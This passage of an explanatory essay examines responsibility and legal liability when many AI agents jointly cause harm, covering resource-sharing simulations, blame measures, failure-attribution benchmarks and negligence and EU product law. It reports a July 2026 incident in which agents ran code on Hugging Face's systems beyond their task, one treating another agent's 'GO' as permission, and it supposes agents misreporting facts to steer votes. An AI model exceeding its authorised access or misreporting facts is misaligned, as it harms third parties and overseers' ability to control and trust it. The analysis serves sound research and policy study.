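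These failures had less to do with competition than they seem to. Emptying the lake in the first month is a bad plan even for a purely selfish agent, because it gives up 11 months of fishing. Piatti and colleagues found that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Survival times improved when a prompt asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of this prompt, which includes the largest sustainable catch, so the agents didn't have to do the hardest arithmetic themselves.

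Later studies often change the rules, so their results are hard to compare. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussions and the hint, and reports survival as the percentage of the 12 rounds that the resource lasts, not the percentage of runs that reach the end. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o's resources lasted an average of 9.3 rounds, which would be about 78% survival on the newer measure instead of 53.3%.

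*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added hunger and lawmaking. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish per round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. The laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, none of which was among the strongest available by then. Each row of the table covers 40 runs. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group expels someone.

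| Lake and rules | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plenty of fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty of fish, laws | 75.0% |
| Barely enough fish, no laws | 5.0% |
| Barely enough fish, laws | 5.0% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
| Too few fish, laws | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, one agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |
| Too few fish, laws and a shared reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |

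The gain from laws in the plentiful lake is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons. In the poorest lake, the sustainable catch eventually falls to 28 units while five agents need 35, so restraint alone can't save everyone. Extended reasoning and the reserve raised the success rate equally, but groups expelled members in all 11 successes with extended reasoning and kept all five agents in ten of the 11 with the reserve.

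Without those aids, the agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Across all three lakes, only 1.6% of proposals passed if a preview named the agent to be expelled. Rehm then had the models vote repeatedly on one law while changing only a few details. They approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. In a related test, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

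### How far a lake can stand for a society

These experiments show that agents can ruin a resource they all need, and that rules, reserves and the framing of a choice can greatly change the outcome. They are much weaker evidence that less restrained agents will take over a market, because neither includes the growth that drives the used-car example. In GovSim, the greedy newcomer remains one agent out of five however much it catches. Rehm's agents can starve, but the successful ones don't multiply, attract customers or lead developers to copy them.

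The simulated groups also lack most of the features that make Critch's story or gradual disempowerment likely or unlikely. They have no courts, shareholders or outside public that might step in, and they last 12 rounds. In most versions the agents have equal rights, which is rarely true of companies or countries. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) begins to address this inequality with a game in which one agent may take everything left in the shared pool.

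Language models also imitate people imperfectly. The same paper cites a comparison with 20 datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. This matters little for studying a market made up entirely of AI agents, but a great deal for predicting how voters or workers would react to losing their influence. Both uses call for caution because one sentence had a large effect in Rehm's tests, and a result that depends so much on wording may not hold in a slightly different setting.

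Real marketplaces could provide better evidence. A platform that hosts thousands of selling agents could record how closely owners supervise them and how quickly, if at all, the less supervised ones gain customers. Regulators would have a few years to act if the advantage were 5% a month, while at 0.05% ordinary complaints and bad reviews might be enough to offset it.

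## Deciding which agent is responsible

Even with a complete record of what thousands of selling agents did, a regulator would have to decide which of them to hold responsible for a harm. Three questions are easy to confuse: which agents caused the harm, which of them (if any) deserve blame, and which people have to answer for it. Suppose a bookkeeping agent pays an invoice twice because an employee mistyped the agent's instructions. The agent caused the overpayment, but few people would blame it, and the company that runs it still has to get the money back.

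### Five agents and one crash

Suppose five agents each send 30 requests to an address-lookup service that fails at 100. Together they send 150, and the service crashes. Under the but-for test, the best-known test of causation, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one agent had sent nothing, the other four would still have sent 120 requests, so by this test none of the five caused the crash. The removal test for distributed agency uses the same reasoning, so whenever a harm is distributed by that test, no single participant caused it by the but-for test.

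Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round this by asking how much else would have had to change before an agent became decisive. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed, then

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Removing one of the five agents leaves a total of 120, and removing a second leaves 90. Each agent is therefore one change away from being decisive, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to change their votes before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

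The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the outcome into shares instead. Imagine adding the agents one at a time in a random order. The fourth to arrive takes the total from 90 to 120 and crashes the service. Each agent is fourth in a fifth of the possible orders, so its share is 1/5. In general, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

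where $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is 1 if the group $S$ would crash the service by itself and 0 if it would not. Here the bracket is 1 only when $S$ has three members. There are four such groups for each agent, and each has a weight of $3!\,1!/5! = 1/20$, which gives 4/20, or 1/5.

| Agents and requests | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, 30 each | 1 each | 1/4 each |
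| Five agents, 30 each | 1/2 each | 1/5 each |
| Ten agents, 30 each | 1/7 each | 1/10 each |
| One agent with 80, four with 30 each | 1/2 each | 3/5 for the large one, 1/10 for each of the others |

The degrees of responsibility add up to 2.5 in the original example and to 4 when there are four agents. These totals can exceed one because the degree measures how close each agent was to being decisive, and all four agents can be fully decisive at once. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree "does not act like probability at all". Shapley values, by contrast, add up to one because they divide a single outcome among the agents.

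The degree of responsibility would be useful to an engineer looking for weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest that in a system built to survive faults, no component should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. The Shapley value would be more useful to five companies splitting a $1,000 repair bill, since it sets each company's share at $200. In the last row of the table, the owner of the large agent would pay $600, although that agent sent only 40% of the requests.

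The degree of responsibility is the same for all five agents in that row, which seems wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each agent by the size of its contribution. The large agent's degree of responsibility is then $80/(80+30)$, or about 0.73, and each small agent's is $30/(30+80)$, or about 0.27. But weights don't help when every contribution is decisive. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They put both people's degree at 1/2, but by their own definition it is 1, with or without weights, since removing either pile would have saved the porch. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each person, so it doesn't reflect the sizes of the piles either.

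Timing can also complicate responsibility. Suppose the first four agents crash the service and the fifth agent's requests arrive a second later. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. On their account, Billy did not cause the bottle to break, provided that the description of events includes whose rock hit it. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) instead hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They point out that most people would condemn both of two assassins who fired at the same moment, whichever bullet landed first. A developer deciding which agents to correct should probably side with Baier and colleagues, because the late agent behaved exactly like the others.

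### What the agents could have known

An agent can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose one of the five agents thought it equally likely that nobody else was using the service and that four others were about to send 30 requests each. Its degree of blame is

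$$\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

An agent's degree of responsibility can differ greatly from its degree of blame. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

If blame depended only on what an agent actually believed, ignorance would be too easy an excuse. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about the danger, so the degree of blame is zero when calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. The same calculation gives a high degree of blame when it uses what the doctor should have believed.

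Baier and colleagues make a related distinction between causal and strategic responsibility for groups. A group is causally responsible if its members could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they actually did. Any two of the five agents meet this condition. The group is strategically responsible only if its members also knew enough to be sure of avoiding the outcome. Two agents that stay away can be sure the service will survive only if they know the other three are limited to 30 requests each.

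Measuring blame one agent at a time can miss nearly all of it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes that his own catch makes no difference, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman has almost no blame because he was right that he couldn't change the result, yet the group is plainly at fault.

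They first measure the group's blame, which depends on how far the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating and on what that would have cost. If no two of them speak the same language, the group's blame is close to zero, but if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, it is high. They then use the Shapley value to divide this blame among the members. In another example, a committee fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted. Two members have the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost one 2,000 units and the other only 500. The first member's degree of blame is about 0.073 and the second's is about 0.120, because the second could more easily have helped.

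Friedenberg and Halpern recommend the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets three conditions. It divides all of the group's blame among the members, ignores their names, and never gives a member less blame for contributing more. They acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject the first condition. Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite share of it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a rule that relaxes the same condition, so that the shares need not add up exactly, to gain a property the Shapley value lacks. A company needs the shares to add up when it is dividing a bill, but not when it is deciding which agents to retrain.

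### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the name "the problem of many hands" for a difficulty in modern government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People commonly respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official personally caused and whether that official acted willingly.

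Responsibility is harder to assign with agents. The three agents that acted on the manufacturer's misread chart all added to the waste, but each did its own job correctly. Authority can also be unclear. In July 2026, one of the OpenAI agents took another's "GO" as permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems.

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker can no longer predict its behaviour and so cannot fairly be held responsible. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody is responsible. His argument concerned one machine at a time. A group of agents widens the gap, because even a developer that could predict its own agent perfectly might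 not know which other agents it would meet.

A responsibility gap can also be partial. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses cases such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where some people clearly were responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. Investigators of an accident involving AI agents could likewise find several minor lapses that together don't adequately explain who should answer for it.

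### Can there be a harm for which nobody is responsible?

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met: the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong; the person's action was a cause of the outcome; and the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions.

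The second condition uses the NESS test, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Any four of the five agents were enough to crash the service, but three were not, so each agent was a necessary part of a set of four. All five therefore count as causes, whereas the but-for test counts none of them.

Voids can still arise from the other two conditions. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places that were equally likely. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Voids can also come from reasonable but false beliefs, as with the two prescribing agents that could not read each other's records. Each had good reason to think its drug was safe. In an earlier paper about committees, Braham and van Hees argued that voids are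 rare. They later conceded that this argument is not very convincing outside committees, and the agents in most multi-agent systems do not vote.

They also prove that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and "fragmented" responsibility only if it has a dictator, meaning one participant who can force any outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied among Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote breaks the tie in favor of Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, while Charlie does not. A member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring someone from that field, but not for hiring a man.

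A company that runs a team of agents makes this choice when it designs the team. If one agent has the final say on everything, it is easy to see where a decision came from, but a flaw in that agent affects every decision. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, which seems sensible for agents too. A company can act on a finding that one agent chose the wrong supplier and another chose the wrong date.

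Whether AI agents meet the first condition is an open question. They can plan, and a few of the OpenAI agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical. Braham and van Hees say that we hold people responsible to signal that they should change or keep up their conduct. A developer can change an agent's conduct by retraining it, without deciding whether it deserved blame. But if agents can't be responsible, every harm they cause leaves a responsibility void unless some person meets the three conditions.

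### What developers should have foreseen

The natural reply to Matthias is that the people who build and deploy agents can be responsible for what the agents do without predicting each action. The owner of an aggressive dog can foresee that it may bite a visitor without knowing which one. By the same reasoning, a developer is responsible for kinds of group behaviour that it could have foreseen and prevented, even if nobody predicted the details. The July 2026 incident fits this reply well, because OpenAI's staff had seen one of the message boards before the attack began.

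The reply is weaker when the group forms from several companies' agents. Suppose each of the five agents that crashed the address service belongs to a different firm. Each firm tested its own agent, saw it send 30 requests, and found no problem. If each firm expected at most two other agents to use the service at the same time, it expected at most 90 requests, and its degree of blame is zero given what it believed. But that belief would have been careless if the service had published the number of connected agents. A firm that should have expected all five agents has a degree of blame of 1/2.

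The service's operator may be the best person to answer for the crash, despite running none of the agents. The operator could easily have refused the hundredth request without knowing anything about the agents or their owners. Many shared systems have someone in this position, such as the operator of a marketplace or payment network, or the owner of a file store. Saying that the developers should have foreseen the problem can draw attention away from these people.

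Responsibility for a bank run is harder to assign. The developers of banking assistants can all foresee one, since bank runs are centuries old. But restraining one assistant only hurts its own user, so no developer has a reasonable alternative by itself. Friedenberg and Halpern's approach is more helpful here because it is based on what the developers could have done together. If they could easily have agreed on a common delay, they are to blame as a group for not doing so. If no such agreement was possible, the banks or their regulator may be at fault.

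A developer's claim of surprise is most plausible when agents from different companies develop a practice that none of them showed in testing. No developer could have foreseen the practice in any useful detail, and perhaps nobody was in a position to see it happening. Once it has happened, a developer that keeps running its agents unchanged can no longer claim to be surprised. Whether a court would accept any of these arguments is a separate question of liability law.

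### Could the group itself be responsible?

Some philosophers fill the responsibility gap by treating the group as an agent in its own right. Their best-known argument starts from how votes combine. Suppose three agents check an invoice, which their company pays only if the supplier is approved, the goods have arrived and the price is right. The software takes a majority vote on each condition.

| | Supplier approved? | Goods arrived? | Price right? | Would pay? |
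|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The payment goes through although all three agents would have refused it. The group reaches a verdict that none of its members holds, so it can seem to have a view of its own. Philip Pettit concluded from cases like this that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider that conclusion too quick. Any of the three agents could have blocked the payment by voting "no" on a question where it believed the answer was "yes". If it was permissible to vote that way, each member had an alternative and there is no void in responsibility.

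That answer may work for politicians, but it is a poor one for AI agents, because a company wants each agent to report honestly whether the goods have arrived. An agent that had learned to misreport facts to steer decisions would be a bigger problem than one wrong payment. A better answer is that the person who designed the voting rule is responsible, because they chose to count votes question by question. If the software had asked each agent for its overall verdict, the company would not have paid the invoice.

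The main objection to blaming groups is that it weakens the responsibility of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the question of how to hold a whole group responsible for harm that only a few members directly caused, without letting those few off or treating the rest unjustly. For groups of AI agents, letting the few off is the more serious danger. Unlike a company, which has money and a reputation to lose and still exists the following year, a group of agents usually owns nothing and may disappear when its task ends. Blaming it would therefore penalize nobody and might protect the people who set it up.

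Treating a group as an agent can still help predict its behaviour, and doing so doesn't require blaming the group. If a group keeps pursuing the same aim while its members come and go, as the OpenAI agents did for several days, an investigator will learn more by asking what the group is trying to do than by studying one member.

### How well AI can find the agent at fault

All these theories assume that somebody knows which agent did what. Finding out is slow, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The teams were trying to answer real-world questions, often by browsing the web. An algorithm put together all the teams except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

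Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it went wrong. They looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. The labelling took more than 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their own first labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed.

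Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as an investigator. In the first, the model read the whole record at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled as the mistake. In the third, it picked out the half of the record more likely to contain the mistake, then repeated the process on that half. The table averages the results for the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

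| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at identifying the responsible agent was worse than guessing at identifying the step. Reading everything seems to help a model compare the agents but make it harder to locate a particular line. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o. Finding the right agent is also easier than finding the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so an investigator can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

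The methods were more useful across many runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but a method that is wrong nearly half the time is too unreliable to settle which agent caused a particular accident.

Accuracy had improved somewhat by October 2026. *DeFA* (2026) applied the one-step-at-a-time method to the same 184 failures, using three models as investigators. The models identified the right agent in 41–47% of cases and the exact step in 22–27%, and came within three steps of it in about 60%. *DeFA* uses these results as a baseline for its own method, so they probably understate what was possible in 2026.

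The tests have become larger and stricter too. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor dataset, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 software frameworks. Each run originally succeeded but failed after one error was inserted, so the cause is known without relying on an expert's opinion. *BLADE* (2026) removes any clues to where the errors were inserted and withholds the correct answers, making the test closer to a real investigation.

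But a dataset built in this way contains only failures that one error was enough to cause, so the five agents and their 150 requests could not appear in it. The definition of a decisive error also fits them badly. If the agents take turns, and correcting the first makes the later ones hold back too, the first agent counts as at fault merely because it went first. If the others still send their requests, there is no decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a better approach by allowing several steps in a run to have contributed to the failure. Until such tests are common, high scores will mostly show that a tool can trace harms with a single source, which are the least like harms from distributed agency.

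### Why tracing gets harder in large groups

Long records are the most obvious obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the right step. Even those records are short by current standards, as some transcripts from the July 2026 incident ran to millions of tokens. Having more agents also makes the task harder, because a random guess is right 20% of the time among five agents but less than 0.1% of the time among 1,200.

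An investigator also has to know who wrote each entry. In Who&When, every step has one known author, but agents on a shared message board can post under any name, and one of the OpenAI agents accidentally used another's. Names can mislead even when agents don't misuse them. If an agent hands its notes to a fresh copy halfway through a job and the copy acts on a mistake in them, the record may show one name for two agents, or two names for what their owner regards as one agent. Identity and logging systems can help, but only if every company involved uses them.

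Agents that share a model bring back the question of what counts as one agent. Suppose all five agents run on the same model, which sends 30 requests by default. Changing that default to 15 would have halved the total to 75 and prevented the crash, so the model's degree of responsibility is 1, while each agent's is still 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* observes that disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about how to describe the situation, and this is one of them. The five companies that have to share the repair bill still need the agents' separate figures, because each of them chose to run the model. (If they ask another copy of the same model to investigate, it may see nothing odd about sending 30 requests.)

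## Who is legally liable

The five companies whose agents crashed the address-lookup service could agree to pay $200 each. If they disagreed, a court would have to apply ordinary liability law, because neither California nor the European Union has special rules on compensation for harm that several AI agents cause together.

Suppose Nora, who is allergic to nuts, asks her shopping agent to order a nut-free cake from an online marketplace. The bakery has sold out, so its agent offers a different cake and truthfully lists almonds among the ingredients. The marketplace's agent compares the two cakes by size, price and delivery time, and labels the second one "equivalent". Nora's agent accepts the substitute based on that label, without reading the ingredients. Nora eats a slice and spends three days in hospital.

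A start-up built Nora's agent, and the bakery chain and the marketplace each built their own. No agent's actions would have hurt her on their own, and if any one of the agents had acted differently, she would not have been hurt. Her medical bills and lost pay come to 20,000, and a court values her suffering at 10,000. Both amounts are in dollars if she lives in California and in euros if she lives in the EU.

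### Negligence

Negligence is the usual legal claim for harm caused by carelessness. Nora must prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm. She must prove this separately for each company she sues.

The duty is the easiest part to establish. The California Legislature summarises the state's general rule as being that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A duty would be harder to establish if the agents had ordered 40 cakes instead of four and Nora had lost only money. Courts in the United States and England are generally reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so she would probably have to rely on her contracts.

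Carelessness is harder to prove, because each company can say that it relied on another. The bakery told the truth about the almonds. The start-up relied on the marketplace's "equivalent" label, and the marketplace expected buyers' agents to check for allergens. Nora's strongest claim is probably against the marketplace, since it labelled food as equivalent without checking the ingredients.

The companies might also argue that they could not have foreseen how three separate agents would interact, but a court would normally ask only whether they could have foreseen this kind of harm. Maartje Nugteren makes a similar point about European regulation in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. A company can't test its agent with every possible partner, but as agents from different companies routinely work together, the claim that the risks are unforeseeable becomes less credible.

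All three agents are causes of Nora's illness under the but-for test, but she also has to show that a company's carelessness made the difference. Suppose the start-up should have tested its agent on 20 orders with misleading labels and did not. If the agent skips the ingredients in one order out of 100, those 20 tests would have missed the problem about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). So even though the start-up was careless, Nora probably can't show that the tests would have prevented her illness.

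The but-for test fails when contributions are redundant, as with the five agents that sent 150 requests. US courts often ask instead whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California also has a rule for cases where nobody can tell which of several careless people did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye. The state's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. That rule would help Nora only if every company she sued had been careless, which is what she has most trouble proving.

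### The defence that California has removed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from answering Nora's claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

Nora still has to prove the rest of her case. AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The marketplace can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that Nora's agent should have read the ingredients. The second argument is usually more useful when agents have several owners.

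### Product liability in the European Union

In the EU, Nora can bring a claim without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires her to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive treats software as a product and a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so Nora can make a claim over any of the three agents.

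The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to update their national laws to match. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still governs older products. An agent released in November 2026 therefore falls under the old rules, though courts may have to decide which rules apply if later updates change it substantially.

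A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it, including connected ones. This helps Nora, because if inaccurate labels were foreseeable, the start-up can't defend its agent by showing that it works well with accurate ones. But the court still judges one product at a time. If each of the three agents were as safe as people could expect, Nora would have no claim under the directive, even though the combination put her in hospital.

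Nora also needs evidence, but she has only an order confirmation, while the companies have the agents' logs. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Nora shows that what she is trying to prove is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions. A company only has to disclose evidence it has, so the disclosure duty is of little use if nobody logged the messages the agents exchanged.

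A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer whose agent learned unexpected behaviour from other agents would probably try this defence. Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence or, within limits, introduce new ones.

The biggest gap is in the kinds of harm the directive covers:

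- It compensates people, not companies.
- It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and any data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately.
- It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the price of 36 unwanted cakes.
- It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so Nora would have one defendant fewer if volunteers had made her agent.

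The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When software acts for a principal

If Nora had sent a human assistant to buy the cake, the law of principal and agent would apply. A principal must honor agreements an agent makes within its actual or apparent authority, and an employer generally pays for harm that employees carelessly cause at work. Anyone relying on these rules has to prove who the principal was and that the act was within the agent's authority or job.

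AI agents are not legal persons, so US law generally treats them as tools of the people who use them, and those people are often bound by what their agents agree to. The bakery's agent made an offer for the bakery, and Nora's agent accepted it for her. That weakens any claim Nora has against the bakery, which delivered exactly the cake it had described.

The rule helps her more against the marketplace. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, the marketplace is responsible for its agent's label.

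Deciding what a principal knew is harder. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) resembles Nora's case because it involved a seller's program, buyers' accounts and a platform. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left few offers on its market. Its software then forced some customers' accounts to buy from a trading program run by another firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine reversed the trades, partly because it considered them an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, since the program could only follow its instructions, and ruled against Quoine. A programmer's knowledge is a less reliable guide to what a language-model agent will do.

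When several agents are involved, even who the principal is can be unclear. If Nora's agent had paid another company's agent to check the ingredients, she would first have to establish whether the checker was working for her, for the start-up or for its own developer. An agent can also give permission that it has no authority to give, as with the "GO" message in the July 2026 incident.

### Who pays if one company cannot

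Suppose Nora wins against all three companies, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the marketplace, 30% on the start-up and 10% on the bakery. If liability is joint and several, she can collect the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then try to recover the others' shares. If liability is several, each company owes her only its own share. In California, liability is joint and several for economic losses such as medical bills, but several for suffering.

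| Rule | All three can pay | The start-up is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 30,000 | 21,000 |
| California's combination | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The EU directive allows joint and several liability among companies that are liable for the same damage. It also prevents a company from paying less because a third party contributed to the harm. If Nora could prove only that the marketplace's agent was defective, the marketplace would owe her the full amount even though the other agents had contributed to her illness. Her own fault can reduce the payment, so all three companies would probably argue that she should have read the label on the box.

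### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, but it does not give Nora a right to compensation. The Act can help her indirectly, because under the product liability directive, courts presume a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the harm in question.

Agents are not a separate category under the Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, and calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in employment or law enforcement, and will now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The 2026 amendments left the Act's core obligations intact, according to Hogan Lovells'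 *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026).

Shopping agents are unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Their developers' main duty, which took effect in August 2026, is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Most other AI systems are subject to no duties under the Act. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions that, when it first proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this position.

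Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, points out that the rules for high-risk systems require a provider to analyse how its system interacts with others but give it no mechanism for sharing its findings with the other providers. Draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked agents that serve a single high-risk purpose as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing its product into harmless-looking pieces. The guidelines do not cover the collective risks of agents under separate control.

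Reports of serious incidents are fragmented too. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and each describes only what appears in its own logs. An accident like Nora's might go unreported.

Nugteren recommends verifiable identifiers for agents and shared standards for logging their interactions, which would also give Nora better evidence. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want more oversight of the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. That could suit a company's own team of agents, but Nora's three agents had no common coordinator. Nugteren thinks competition law may be the better tool when agents collude on prices.

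### Legal consequences of the July 2026 incident

By early December 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had led to at least two lawsuits and to investigations on both sides of the Atlantic, but no reported judgment or fine. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", according to City & State PA (2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

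The first of the two lawsuits came on the same day as the subpoena. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's laws on unfair competition and computer access. The group wants an injunction, not damages. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property, so the court may first have to decide whether that includes the resources the group says it spent responding to the incident.

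The complaint also alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this knowingly or through "willful blindness". The transcripts show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time. The court may therefore have to decide whether an agent's written reasoning can count as its company's knowledge, or whether the warnings that staff missed are enough.

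California filed its own suit on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state calls the attack foreseeable and accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, creating a public nuisance and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

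The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The number of agents could affect the total penalty. One violation for each of the 41 servers on which the agents ran code would cost $102,500, while one for each of the roughly 700 participating agents would cost $1.75 million. Both sums are small for OpenAI, so a court order could matter more.

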